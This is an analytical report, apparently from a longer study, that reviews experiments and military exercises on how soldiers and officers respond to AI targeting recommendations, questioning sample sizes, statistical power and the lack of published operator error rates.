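The cadets shot about seven in ten of the people with cameras in clear footage and more than eight in ten in blurred footage. The researchers had chosen a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in real operations.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the cadets as hesitant to shoot. They write that in clear footage cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. This contradicts their own model, and the two figures average 82.5%, while the overall share of correct decisions was 77.6%. Both discrepancies would disappear if 96.1% were the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% the share of shots that were correct. On that reading,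 nearly a third of the shots hit an unarmed person, and the cadets' main fault was firing too readily.

### Could 81 cadets have revealed an effect?

A result without statistical significance may mean that labels do nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect what they do. The raw percentages give a first idea:

| Labels | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
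|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper reports these percentages for the cabin clips alone, but they average to the totals for all clips, so they almost certainly cover both kinds. Over both rounds, cadets decided correctly about 76% of the time with correct labels, 74% with no labels and 75% with wrong labels.

The standard error of the difference between two of these percentages is roughly $\sqrt{2v/n}$, where $n$ is the number of decisions with each kind of label and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the objects. An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect 2.8 times the standard error. Across all clips, $n$ is 324 and $v$ is about 0.095, so the experiment would probably have detected an average effect of seven percentage points or more.

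That is enough to rule out anything like the deference in the drone experiments. If participants had reversed correct decisions after seeing wrong labels as often as the undergraduates did after the robot disagreed, about 53% of the time, the share of correct decisions would have dropped from 74% to 35%. At the West Point cadets' rate of about 10%, it would have dropped by seven points, which is at the limit of what the experiment could detect.

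The average hides how easily the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from correct labels in the camera clips, where they could have helped most. Cadets got most of the rifle, gun and phone clips right without labels, so correct labels could improve little there. But each cadet saw only about one camera clip with each kind of label. For those clips $n$ is about 81 and $v$ about 0.18, so a correct label would have had to raise correct decisions by about 19 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a five-point improvement would have taken about 1,100 cadets, or far more camera clips for each one.

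### Why the cadets ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer their own explanation. They had told the cadets at the start that the labels could be wrong, so some may have decided to ignore them altogether. They add that people tend to prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine, even when they believe the machine is probably accurate.

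Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake, which supports the first explanation. Half of the labels were wrong, and each question had only two possible answers, so the labels were no more useful than a coin toss and ignoring them was the best strategy. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how cadets would treat labels that are right 95% of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the accuracy at 80% next time.

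The cadets also reported more influence from the labels than their decisions show. After each clip, they said whether the labels had affected their decision positively, negatively or not at all. For wrong labels, 34.2% of answers reported a negative effect in clear footage and 45.2% in blurred footage. For correct labels, reports of a positive effect rose from 29.1% to 37.7%. The researchers infer that people rely on labels more when they see less, which is plausible, but the cadets' decisions do not support this. In blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, a difference well within the range of chance.

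Comparing the two rounds is risky because different cadets took part in each. Twelve of the 27 cadets in the blurred round were in their second year, but none of the 54 in the clear round were. A third of the blurred group had taken the academy's course in military ethics, compared with 57% of the clear group, but a third of the blurred group said they had experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11% of the clear group. Showing every cadet both clear and blurred clips would have avoided the problem.

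More than half of the cadets in each round called the scenarios mostly or completely realistic, but cadets also commented that the same actors kept reappearing, the enemy was obviously hostile, and the friendly soldiers did not wear Australian or allied uniforms. Some found 20 seconds too long and felt no urgency, and a gunner who has time to study a person's hands needs a label less than one who has two seconds.

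### A replica of fielded targeting software

The Australian cadets decided whether to shoot someone they could see, but an officer who approves air strikes may see only a summary of intelligence and an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross (2026) studied this second kind of decision in *Black Box Warfare*. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

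The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, describes the study as an experimental survey. In simulated decisions, participants would assess intelligence about a target supplied by either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they doubted the AI and did not know who would be accountable for its errors.

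Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

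This is algorithm aversion, but it describes only the difference in how operators treat two sources, so it cannot show how many bad nominations they approve. Suppose operators approve 90% of nominations from human analysts and 80% of those from software, whether the nominations are right or wrong. They are averse to the algorithm, but they still approve four out of five of its mistakes. Critics who fear that operators rubber-stamp AI nominations are worried about that 80%, which could be dangerously high even if operators would rubber-stamp a human analyst's nominations more often.

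The larger gap at high collateral damage also has more than one possible explanation. Shandler and colleagues think participants may have become more suspicious of the machine as the stakes rose. But if nearly everyone approves strikes with little collateral damage, there is hardly any room for the source to matter. In an invented example, changing the source from human to AI lowers approval from 95% to 93% at low collateral damage, and from 50% to 40% at high collateral damage. The gap grows from two points to ten, yet the odds of approval drop by roughly a third in both cases. Percentage points are the better measure if the aim is to count strikes, and odds are better if the aim is to measure an attitude.

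The second finding, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, is that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. A commenter who summarised the article under Schneier's post describes the additional information as three items of source data, shown only in the second experiment. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to see the source data, and differences between the two samples could explain part of the change.

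Reducing aversion is an improvement only if operators get better at telling right nominations from wrong ones. Source data can help when it contains the clue to the error, such as a recent photograph of children in a courtyard. Outdated source data makes a wrong nomination look well supported, as the military records for the school in Minab would have done for anyone who consulted them. An experiment on whether explanations help has to include nominations with misleading evidence and count wrong acceptances separately from right ones.

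The abstract calls the participants only "Israeli military personnel", which covers conscripts, reservists with civilian jobs and career intelligence officers. They still resemble real operators more than students do, since most Israelis in uniform know someone who has served in a recent war. According to the same reader's summary, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. An average approval rate therefore depends on who takes part, and probably on when the trial is run, because vengefulness is likely to rise after an attack.

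### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked more senior people a more general question. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare them for the highest ranks. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. In *Trust but Verify*, a shorter account for West Point's Modern War Institute, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and calls the officers a convenience sample, which doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

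Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies many features of a product at once so that analysts can estimate the effect of each. Every officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. After each description, the officers rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

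Greater precision raised officers' trust in the technology, which averaged 0.59 at moderate precision, 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision. The 0.11 difference between the lowest and highest is a little under half a step on the original five-point scale. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. One wrote of strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95% accuracy".

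In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 university students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares them to become officers. The students trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Cadets' responses may therefore not represent those of commanders. The two groups differ in age, rank and experience, so the surveys do not show which of these makes senior officers more cautious.

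Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers only gave a rating, which doesn't measure what an officer does with a nomination. They also read descriptions that included the technology's accuracy and how many people it had killed and saved. An operator has to judge accuracy from experience and learns about casualties only after the strike, if at all.

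People also use systems they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. Kreps, George and Lushenko (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, proposed that the American public is similarly more willing to use AI than its trust in AI would suggest. An officer may use a distrusted system because a superior ordered it, because time is short or because the alternative seems worse. Conversely, someone who rates their trust in a system four out of five may still reject a particular nomination after looking at the video. Trust surveys can help predict which systems officers will want to buy or adopt, but they cannot measure an error rate.

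### Why the drone experiments found more deference

The Australian and Israeli researchers found no automation bias, but civilians in the drone experiments gave up many correct answers when a robot contradicted them. Different measures explain part of this conflict. The Israeli researchers compared a machine with a human source, while the drone experiments had no human adviser. The drone participants might have deferred to a human officer even more often than to the robot. If so, both results would be correct, since the same people could prefer human advice to an algorithm's and still defer to the algorithm far too often.

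The Australian experiment is easier to compare with the drone experiments, because both included wrong advice and a known right answer.

| | Drone experiments | Australian experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | students and online volunteers | officer cadets |
| Evidence at the moment of decision | memory of a briefly shown photograph | film still running on the screen |
| Machine's errors | random disagreement in half of the missions | half of the labels wrong |
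| Warning that the machine could be wrong | yes | yes |
| Time to decide | unlimited | about 20 seconds |
| Own answer before the machine's | yes | no |
| Real consequences | none | none |

Several familiar explanations do not account for this difference. The participants who deferred had unlimited time, although time pressure should make people rely more on a machine. They had also committed to an answer beforehand, which should have protected them from bad advice. The warning, which Dobos and colleagues offer as their first explanation, cannot be sufficient alone, because Holbrook and colleagues also told their participants that the robot's advice could be wrong.

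A warning about software errors may work better when people can see the errors themselves. An Australian cadet who saw a wrong label on a rifle knew at once that the software made mistakes and could discount the next label. The drone participants had been told about errors but got no feedback and never caught one. The warning and the visible evidence probably worked together, but neither experiment varied one while keeping the other constant.

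The main remaining explanations for the gap are the participants and the evidence they saw. In the aircraft experiment, cadets gave up right answers roughly 20 percentage points less often than young civilians did on the same task, which gives a rough idea of how much the participants matter. The gap between the undergraduates in the drone experiment and the Australian cadets is much larger. The undergraduates gave up about 53% of their right decisions, while the Australian data are hard to reconcile with wrong labels overturning more than about 6%. If military selection and training account for a difference of about 20 points on any task, more than half of the gap must come from something else, most likely the evidence on the screen.

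That estimate makes the large assumption that the benefit of being a cadet doesn't depend on the evidence. It may, because someone trained to recognise weapons can use that skill on a film clip but not on a photograph that has vanished. The blurred round was the only direct test of evidence, and it was weak because it involved only 27 cadets, most of whom could still tell a phone from a gun. A better test would show the same clips to soldiers and civilians, and blank the screen before the decision for half of each group. If the soldiers deferred as much as the civilians when the screen was blank, the visible evidence would have been keeping them from deferring more.

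None of the experiments had real consequences, so this can't explain why their results differ. It could still have distorted all of the results, because participants lose nothing by refusing a strike and have no backlog of nominations to review. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Reports from Gaza describe operators who approved nominations in as little as 20 seconds. These operators may have had the same doubts about the software as the participants in *Black Box Warfare*, but no time to act on them.

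## Military exercises that compare crews with and without AI

Most participants in the experiments so far decided alone, from a picture, a film clip or a written case. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which tests whole crews of trained staff in simulated air battles, with and without AI. Most DASH participants are air battle managers, who follow the fight on a screen, direct aircraft and match weapons to targets.

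Each event runs for about two weeks in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Programmers, mostly from private companies, write a decision-support system on the spot, and crews try it in simulations while the programmers revise it. The headline results of the first three events favour the software:

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
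| What the software proposed | actions to take towards a unit or object | weapons for a target already identified | plans combining several forces |
| Speed | decisions 7 times faster | recommendations 16 times faster | under 1 minute, against about 19 for humans |
| Options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | more than the humans produced |
| Errors | on par with humans | on par with humans | best tool 97% valid, humans 48% |

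### Faster answers and longer lists

In DASH 1, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an article from the service's public affairs staff, reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold. But the crews had already practised by the time they used the software. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed, but it can reduce mistakes, and so could have hidden some that the software caused. Having half of the crews start with the software would have evened out the effect of practice.

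If the claim that errors were "on par" means that the software had the same error rate as the humans, then the software produced about three times as many invalid solutions as they did, as well as three times as many valid ones.

Officials and press reports gave several figures for the software's speed in DASH 2. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team leads the series, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude, who works with the same team, told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That is 120 times faster per list, or 400 times faster per option, the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The 120 and 400 figures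 cover only the time taken to produce the list and exclude the time needed to read it.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an operator would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, but the practice simulations lasted only 45 minutes. The software ranked its suggestions, so an operator would probably look only at the first few. In that case, the important figure is how often the top suggestion is wrong, which cannot be determined from the average quality of the whole list.

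Some of the suggestions were unusable. According to DefenseScoop, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. A participating captain said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes Claude's example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being proposed for a target under cloud. The weapon exists and would work on a clear day, so the suggestion was not an invented answer, as the headline implies. This kind of error may be more dangerous, since an operator would probably notice a missile that does not exist sooner than a real one whose sensor does not work through cloud.

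### Why the best tool beat the crews

DASH 3 was harder for the crews. They had an hour to plan responses to problems such as a damaged air base, a strange electromagnetic signal or a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations.

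The 97% figure comes from the best of seven development teams, while the 48% figure describes the human plans in general. Choosing the best team after seeing the results tends to overstate how good its tool is. Suppose seven equally good tools each have a 70% chance of solving any given problem, and each attempts 20. The best score among them will average about 83%, through luck alone. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it makes 97% a poor forecast of the same tool's next score.

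Ohlund listed further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Crews and software received the same briefing and about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, parts of which the crews forgot or misremembered under pressure. The winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the crews, for example by making a quick reference card.

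The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal performance data. Most had trained for air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% figure therefore comes from professionals working outside their usual roles, and it would probably be higher if the same people were at their own consoles.

The software's task was easier in one respect because the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The DASH 2 software had made mistakes when there was cloud over a target, and the 97% may partly reflect fewer chances to make them.

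### The operator's own error rate

The published percentages describe plans that software wrote or that humans wrote, not how often a crew accepted a bad one. Let $v$ be the share of the software's plans that are valid, $a$ the share of valid plans that the crew accepts, and $b$ the share of invalid plans that it accepts. Then:

$$\text{share of accepted plans that are invalid}=\frac{(1-v)\,b}{v\,a+(1-v)\,b}$$

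If 70% of a tool's plans are valid, as in DASH 2, and a crew accepts all of those plus one in ten of the invalid ones, about 4% of the plans it accepts are invalid. If it accepts eight in ten of the invalid ones, the figure is about 26%. The Air Force has published the share of plans that are valid ($v$) for two tools but does not appear to have published the share of invalid plans accepted ($b$) for any crew.

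*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports that the final demonstrations of DASH 2 compared human-only crews with software-assisted crews on speed, quantity and quality. Researchers from the Air Force's human performance wing also recorded workload and how well crews worked with the tools. The Air Force may well have quality scores for the assisted crews. Publishing them would show whether human checking removed the software's errors, left them in place or added new ones.

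In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the first three events in a larger trial called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said that a tasking had taken the crew 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the crew now finished five or six in about the same time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). His remarks in the article do not include an error rate. If each tasking were as likely to contain a mistake as before, the crew would make five or six times as many mistakes per hour. To keep the hourly number constant, the error rate per tasking would have to fall by about 80%.

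### Experiment 3 at Nellis Air Force Base

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which hosts DASH, also ran Experiment 3 in June 2025, an event closer to the targeting work in this report's earlier examples. An application built for the Maven Smart System made recommendations to teams doing dynamic targeting, which means striking targets that appear during an operation. The participants included battle managers, an intelligence analyst and airmen who direct air strikes alongside ground troops.

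Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* that the exercise ran from 4 to 13 June and that companies demonstrated other products for four days. Fletcher, writing for Air Force Times, wrongly gave those four days as the length of the exercise. The length of an individual targeting session is not public.

Operators chose their own courses of action without relying on the application, and observers compared these with its recommendations. The lead planner said that the squadron had designed the scenario to focus on the accuracy of the recommendations rather than their quantity. This design is useful because operators who decide independently cannot simply copy the application. For the same reason, it cannot measure automation bias, which requires showing operators wrong recommendations to see whether they follow them.

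A disagreement between operator and software also does not show which was right. Fletcher writes that staff used the more accurate human information to refine the algorithms. Henley makes the weaker claim that the differences showed complementary strengths of human judgment, such as intuition and experience, and his article gives no accuracy score for either side. The squadron collected more user comments than at any previous event. Such comments can reveal a confusing display, but not a misidentification that no one noticed.

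### Who took part and who ran the trials

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that DASH 3 rotated enlisted staff and officers, both junior and senior, through the operator roles. That mix is an improvement on a class of cadets. The published accounts name several of the squadrons but do not explain how each one chose whom to send, or whether anyone could refuse.

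Commanders' choice of participants could bias the results in either direction, since they may send their best people to a high-profile event or whoever is available. One participant in DASH 2 was the chief of standards and evaluations at an air control squadron, a job that suggests well above average knowledge of procedure. In contrast, an airman in DASH 3 had no electronic warfare experience. Without knowing how many people took part and how experienced they were, it is impossible to tell whether the crews resembled a typical shift.

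*Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps wargaming tournament against an AI opponent, due to start in December 2026. Service members, civilian officials and contractors could apply to take part, and the best performers will win prizes. People who apply for such a contest probably like wargames and computers more than the average sergeant does.

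The Air Force also selected the software. For DASH 3, it read companies' proposals and picked the companies that seemed to understand the problem best. The companies' programmers often sat beside the operators during DASH 2, and sat behind them at MASH. This helps programmers fix confusing displays quickly, which was a main purpose of the events, but it makes the events less suitable for measuring error, because crews in combat won't have programmers with them. An operator can ask the programmer what a strange recommendation means, and may be reluctant to reject it in front of the person who wrote the code.

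The organisers had an interest in the outcome too. Ohlund commanded the host squadron before taking over the team that leads DASH (Collins, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, 2026). After an earlier Nellis trial of Maven, its lead, Captain Edwardo Ramirez, said that the team expected the data to show that AI helped (Henley, *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain*, February 2025). Expecting a result is normal in research, but the findings would be more convincing if outsiders scored the plans without knowing which came from software.

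The same officials have spoken openly about some failures. Claude told reporters about the unusable plans within days of an enthusiastic press release on DASH 2, and Ohlund volunteered most of the reasons to distrust the comparison in DASH 3. The incentives seem to have affected which figures made headlines more than whether problems were disclosed.

### What professional crews add

Trained crews can show things that students cannot. They know what a complete answer looks like, so they can notice a missing tanker aircraft or data link as well as a wrong weapon. They divide work among themselves and handle several taskings at once, which is how workload arises in the real job. They also have work habits that students lack, so a trial can test whether software helps to break those habits. A staff sergeant at DASH 2, for example, said that a need for more information automatically brought one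 type of reconnaissance aircraft to mind, when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew.

However, training may protect people less when the task is unfamiliar, as Ziadeh and Knoche's review suggests. DASH 3 deliberately gave crews an unfamiliar task, with problems from several services, approximate data and software that was new to them. Its results might apply to the first week of a war with new equipment, but less well to the sixth month, when crews know how the software usually behaves and may have stopped checking it.

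The task was also narrower than approving a nomination. In DASH 2, someone had already identified the target, and the crew only had to choose a weapon. If the database listed a school as a barracks, a missile suited to a barracks would still count as a valid match. DASH 1 came closer to a legal question, because its software had to propose actions within constraints such as the rules of engagement. Still, checking a proposal against written constraints in a simulation is easier than deciding from incomplete evidence whether a man on a roof is a fighter, and no participant was accountable for a real death.

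Organisers can make the script less predictable. Henley's 2026 article *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH event in which veteran operators wrote scenarios where the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. Software measured both the unaided and the assisted runs, but the article gives no figures. If the Air Force released the scores, they could provide a useful error rate, because a crew that misses a rule change could approve a strike that is no longer permitted.

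Crews can feel hurried in a simulation, and Ohlund said that DASH 3 deliberately put them under time pressure. Danger is harder to recreate in an office, and personal risk may change behaviour in a different way. The War Zone describes earlier tests in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off, convinced that it would endanger the flight. One case proves little, but battle managers working in downtown Las Vegas do not have that reason to distrust an AI.

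### Large exercises in the field

Army exercises supply some of the physical strain that DASH lacks. In July 2026, nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert during Project Convergence Capstone 6. They faced an opposing force that jammed signals and could move freely. Temperatures reached 50.5°C, and drone batteries performed poorly in the heat. A British brigadier said the free-acting opponent made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*.

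Some soldiers in the Mojave Desert exercise did much the same job as an operator in combat. Scouts launched one drone to find a target and another to destroy it, according to DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026). A scout who is hot, tired and fighting a real opponent can mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, and exercise staff who track both sides' vehicles could record the error.

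The Army had the staff to do so: the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* reports that more than 100 assessors collected data. But much of the effort went into the new command network, which simulators flooded with messages to test whether it could handle the load. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* describes a preparatory experiment in March that likewise measured whether data could pass from an aircraft to an artillery unit. On the last day of the exercise, the Army announced that the network was ready to expand across the force. It does not appear to have published how often soldiers at Fort Irwin misidentified a target or accepted a wrong nomination from software.

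The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has tested AI targeting since 2020 in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The first targets were easy. In one early test, an algorithm searched satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In another, soldiers confirmed the software's choice of a decommissioned tank before a message went to a rocket launcher, as OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts. An operator who approved everything the software proposed would have passed both tests if the software had found the tank.

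By October 2021 the search area covered about 7,200 square kilometres and contained thousands of potential targets, and F-35 jets were due to drop live bombs on range targets that the software had selected. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, told reporters that the right measure was how many decisions the team made, not how many targets it found in an hour. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) reported that the number of decisions was enough to crash older computer systems. That number measures tempo, which a team can raise by checking less.

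Later exercises included more of the real process. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco describes soldiers who identified potential targets, filtered them down to lawful ones, ranked them and assigned them to firing units. The filtering step is closer to a legal decision than anything in DASH 2. Soldiers also noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. This suggests that experienced users can catch a gradual decline in quality.

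Probasco's best-known finding is that about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, repeated the comparison in 2026. However, the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it concerns efficiency. The 2003 cell had to find real targets among real civilians, and its mistakes killed people, so equal output doesn't imply equal accuracy.

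The corps hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If only five of them had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds per decision. The corps knows what it has placed on its own ranges, so it could count the wrong decisions, but it does not appear to have published a count.

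## Experiments on soldiers under sleep loss, threat and heavy workload

Large exercises make soldiers hot and tired, but armies rarely publish how many targets those soldiers misidentified. In stress experiments, researchers know how long each soldier has slept and count the errors, but the soldiers mostly shoot, plot coordinates or press buttons, with no software proposing targets. The results can still show which parts of an operator's job are likely to fail first.

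### Sleep loss harms judgment before aim

In 2019, Smith and colleagues allowed 15 active-duty soldiers two hours in bed on each of two nights, and had them tell friend from foe in a shooting task. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* (Smithies, Toth and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. When the task demanded little attention, the soldiers' errors did not rise significantly. Under a heavier load, they made more errors after both nights, and after the second night they also spotted fewer high-value targets. The share of foes they hit did not change significantly under either load, so a test of marksmanship alone would not have shown these effects.

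Fifteen soldiers are too few to show that aim was unharmed. An experiment that compares 15 people with their own rested scores has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The soldiers also did the rested test first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. The error count combined wrong responses to friends and to foes, although failing to fire at an enemy is a very different mistake from shooting a colleague.

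Other experiments in the review by Smithies and colleagues tested jobs closer to an operator's:

| Participants | Sleep allowed or obtained | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 conscripts | about 2 hours, one night | four mental tests at once | worse |
| 22 US marines | 3 hours, one night | air-defence game | no significant change |
| 12 oil-refinery operators | about 3.6 hours, one night | running a simulated plant, quiet or busy | no significant change |
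| 24 naval aviation trainees | 4 hours, one to four nights | simple simulated flight | more lapses |

Smithies and colleagues conclude that short sleep does most harm to performance on dull tasks that depend on staying alert and on demanding tasks in which people must keep shifting their attention. Absorbing tasks with fixed rules seem to help tired people maintain their performance. Smithies and colleagues report which changes were statistically significant but not how large they were, so an error rate cannot be derived from the table.

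Belenky, Penetar and colleagues report in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* that a soldier who has been awake for 90 hours can group rifle shots on a fixed target as tightly as a rested one. When targets pop up at random places and times, the same soldier's performance drops below 10% of its rested level.

Sleep loss also badly impairs surveillance. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014) kept 20 special-forces soldiers awake for three nights but allowed them four hours to sleep each afternoon. Half received caffeine gum and half a placebo. During two-hour night watches, the soldiers had to record brief activity around a building up to 200 metres away. The placebo group scored 6.1 points out of 18, compared with 10.8 for the caffeine group, and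 estimated that they had slept through about 62 of the 120 minutes. An analyst who falls asleep while monitoring a drone feed will miss anything the software fails to flag.

The same soldiers also fired live rounds at cardboard terrorists placed among cardboard hostages, and caffeine did not change how often they hit the terrorists or the hostages. This is weak evidence that sleep loss does not impair decisions about whom to shoot, because the shooting took place at ten in the evening, before the worst hours of the night, and the second and third sessions came after the afternoon sleep. Kamimori and colleagues also did not measure response time, so the placebo group may have maintained its accuracy by taking longer.

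Harris Lieberman, a US Army researcher and one of Kamimori's co-authors, has studied longer and harsher simulations of combat. In a 2005 study, he and his colleagues followed 31 soldiers from an elite unit through about 53 hours of simulated combat with roughly three hours of sleep. The soldiers' vigilance, memory and reasoning got worse. Kamimori and colleagues cite that work when they say that sleep loss can impair thinking as much as moderate drunkenness, or more. In a later study by Lieberman's team, soldiers' thinking seemed to decline more than their physical performance over four days of sustained operations, according to Varanoske, Wells and colleagues (2018) in *Effects of β‐alanine supplementation on physical performance, cognition, endocrine function, and inflammation*.

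In these simulations, soldiers were also hot, hungry and physically exhausted, so the declines cannot be attributed to sleep loss alone. Studies described as a "simulated military operation" may also use civilians and include few operational tasks. In the one by Varanoske and colleagues, 24 of the 40 men had no military experience. Participants spent much of the 24 hours in lectures, though they also completed two treadmill marches with a heavy pack.

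Caffeine trials give a rough, indirect indication of how much sleep loss impairs soldiers' performance. Caffeine also makes rested people more alert, so some of the improvement may not come from countering tiredness. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven trials on military personnel short of sleep, including one by Lieberman on Navy SEAL trainees after about 72 hours awake. Caffeine improved vigilance and response performance by 0.73 standard deviations, enough to put the average person on caffeine ahead of about 77% of those on placebo. The gain was 0.54 for complex thinking and 0.45 for military tasks, but the military tasks included runs and obstacle courses as well as shooting, so the last figure is weak evidence about decisions. In one of the seven trials, 20 men with rifle training stayed awake for 22 hours. Caffeine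 restored the speed at which they hit targets but did not improve their precision.

### Did tired artillery teams stop checking what they fired at?

In 1977, US Army researchers put four five-man artillery teams from the 82nd Airborne Division through simulated combat in a laboratory. The men were aged 18 to 24, and their normal job was to receive a target's location by radio, plot it on a chart, calculate how to aim the guns and pass on the result. In *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, Banderet, Stokes and colleagues describe how the men worked in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber. Role-players sent them scripted radio messages that required about the same amount of work in every six-hour period, so a change in output had to come from the men, not the script.

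Two teams expected to work for up to 86 hours without sleep but gave up after 48 and 45 hours. The other two teams completed two 38-hour stretches with a long rest between them, although one man dropped out. All four teams generally stayed accurate to the end when responding to calls for immediate fire, but in three of them the time needed for a standard correction rose by more than 35%, from about 30 seconds.

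A slowdown like that can lead to errors when an operator has to keep up with software. Someone who checks a nomination every 30 seconds gets through 120 an hour, but only 89 if each check takes 35% longer. If the software still delivers 120, the other 31 either wait or get a hastier check. A trial that lets tired participants take as long as they like will miss the errors this causes.

The teams also had to prepare data for targets that they might fire on later, and the two teams on the long schedule declined much more on this task. *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, a shorter report on the experiment, notes that one team eventually needed more than 300 seconds to fire on prepared targets during busy periods, when Army doctrine required less than 20. Both teams also made errors that would have endangered friendly troops.

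The men were most likely to neglect work that nobody checked. Over 48 hours, the two teams left 95% and 88% of one routine update undone. A single team member was responsible for this update, nobody asked for it, and nobody complained when it was missing. In the least experienced team, the radio operator also left more reports of friendly units' positions undecoded, with the share rising from about 30% to 80%. Looking up whether a target is a protected site is vulnerable to the same neglect, because skipping it saves time and usually has no visible consequence.

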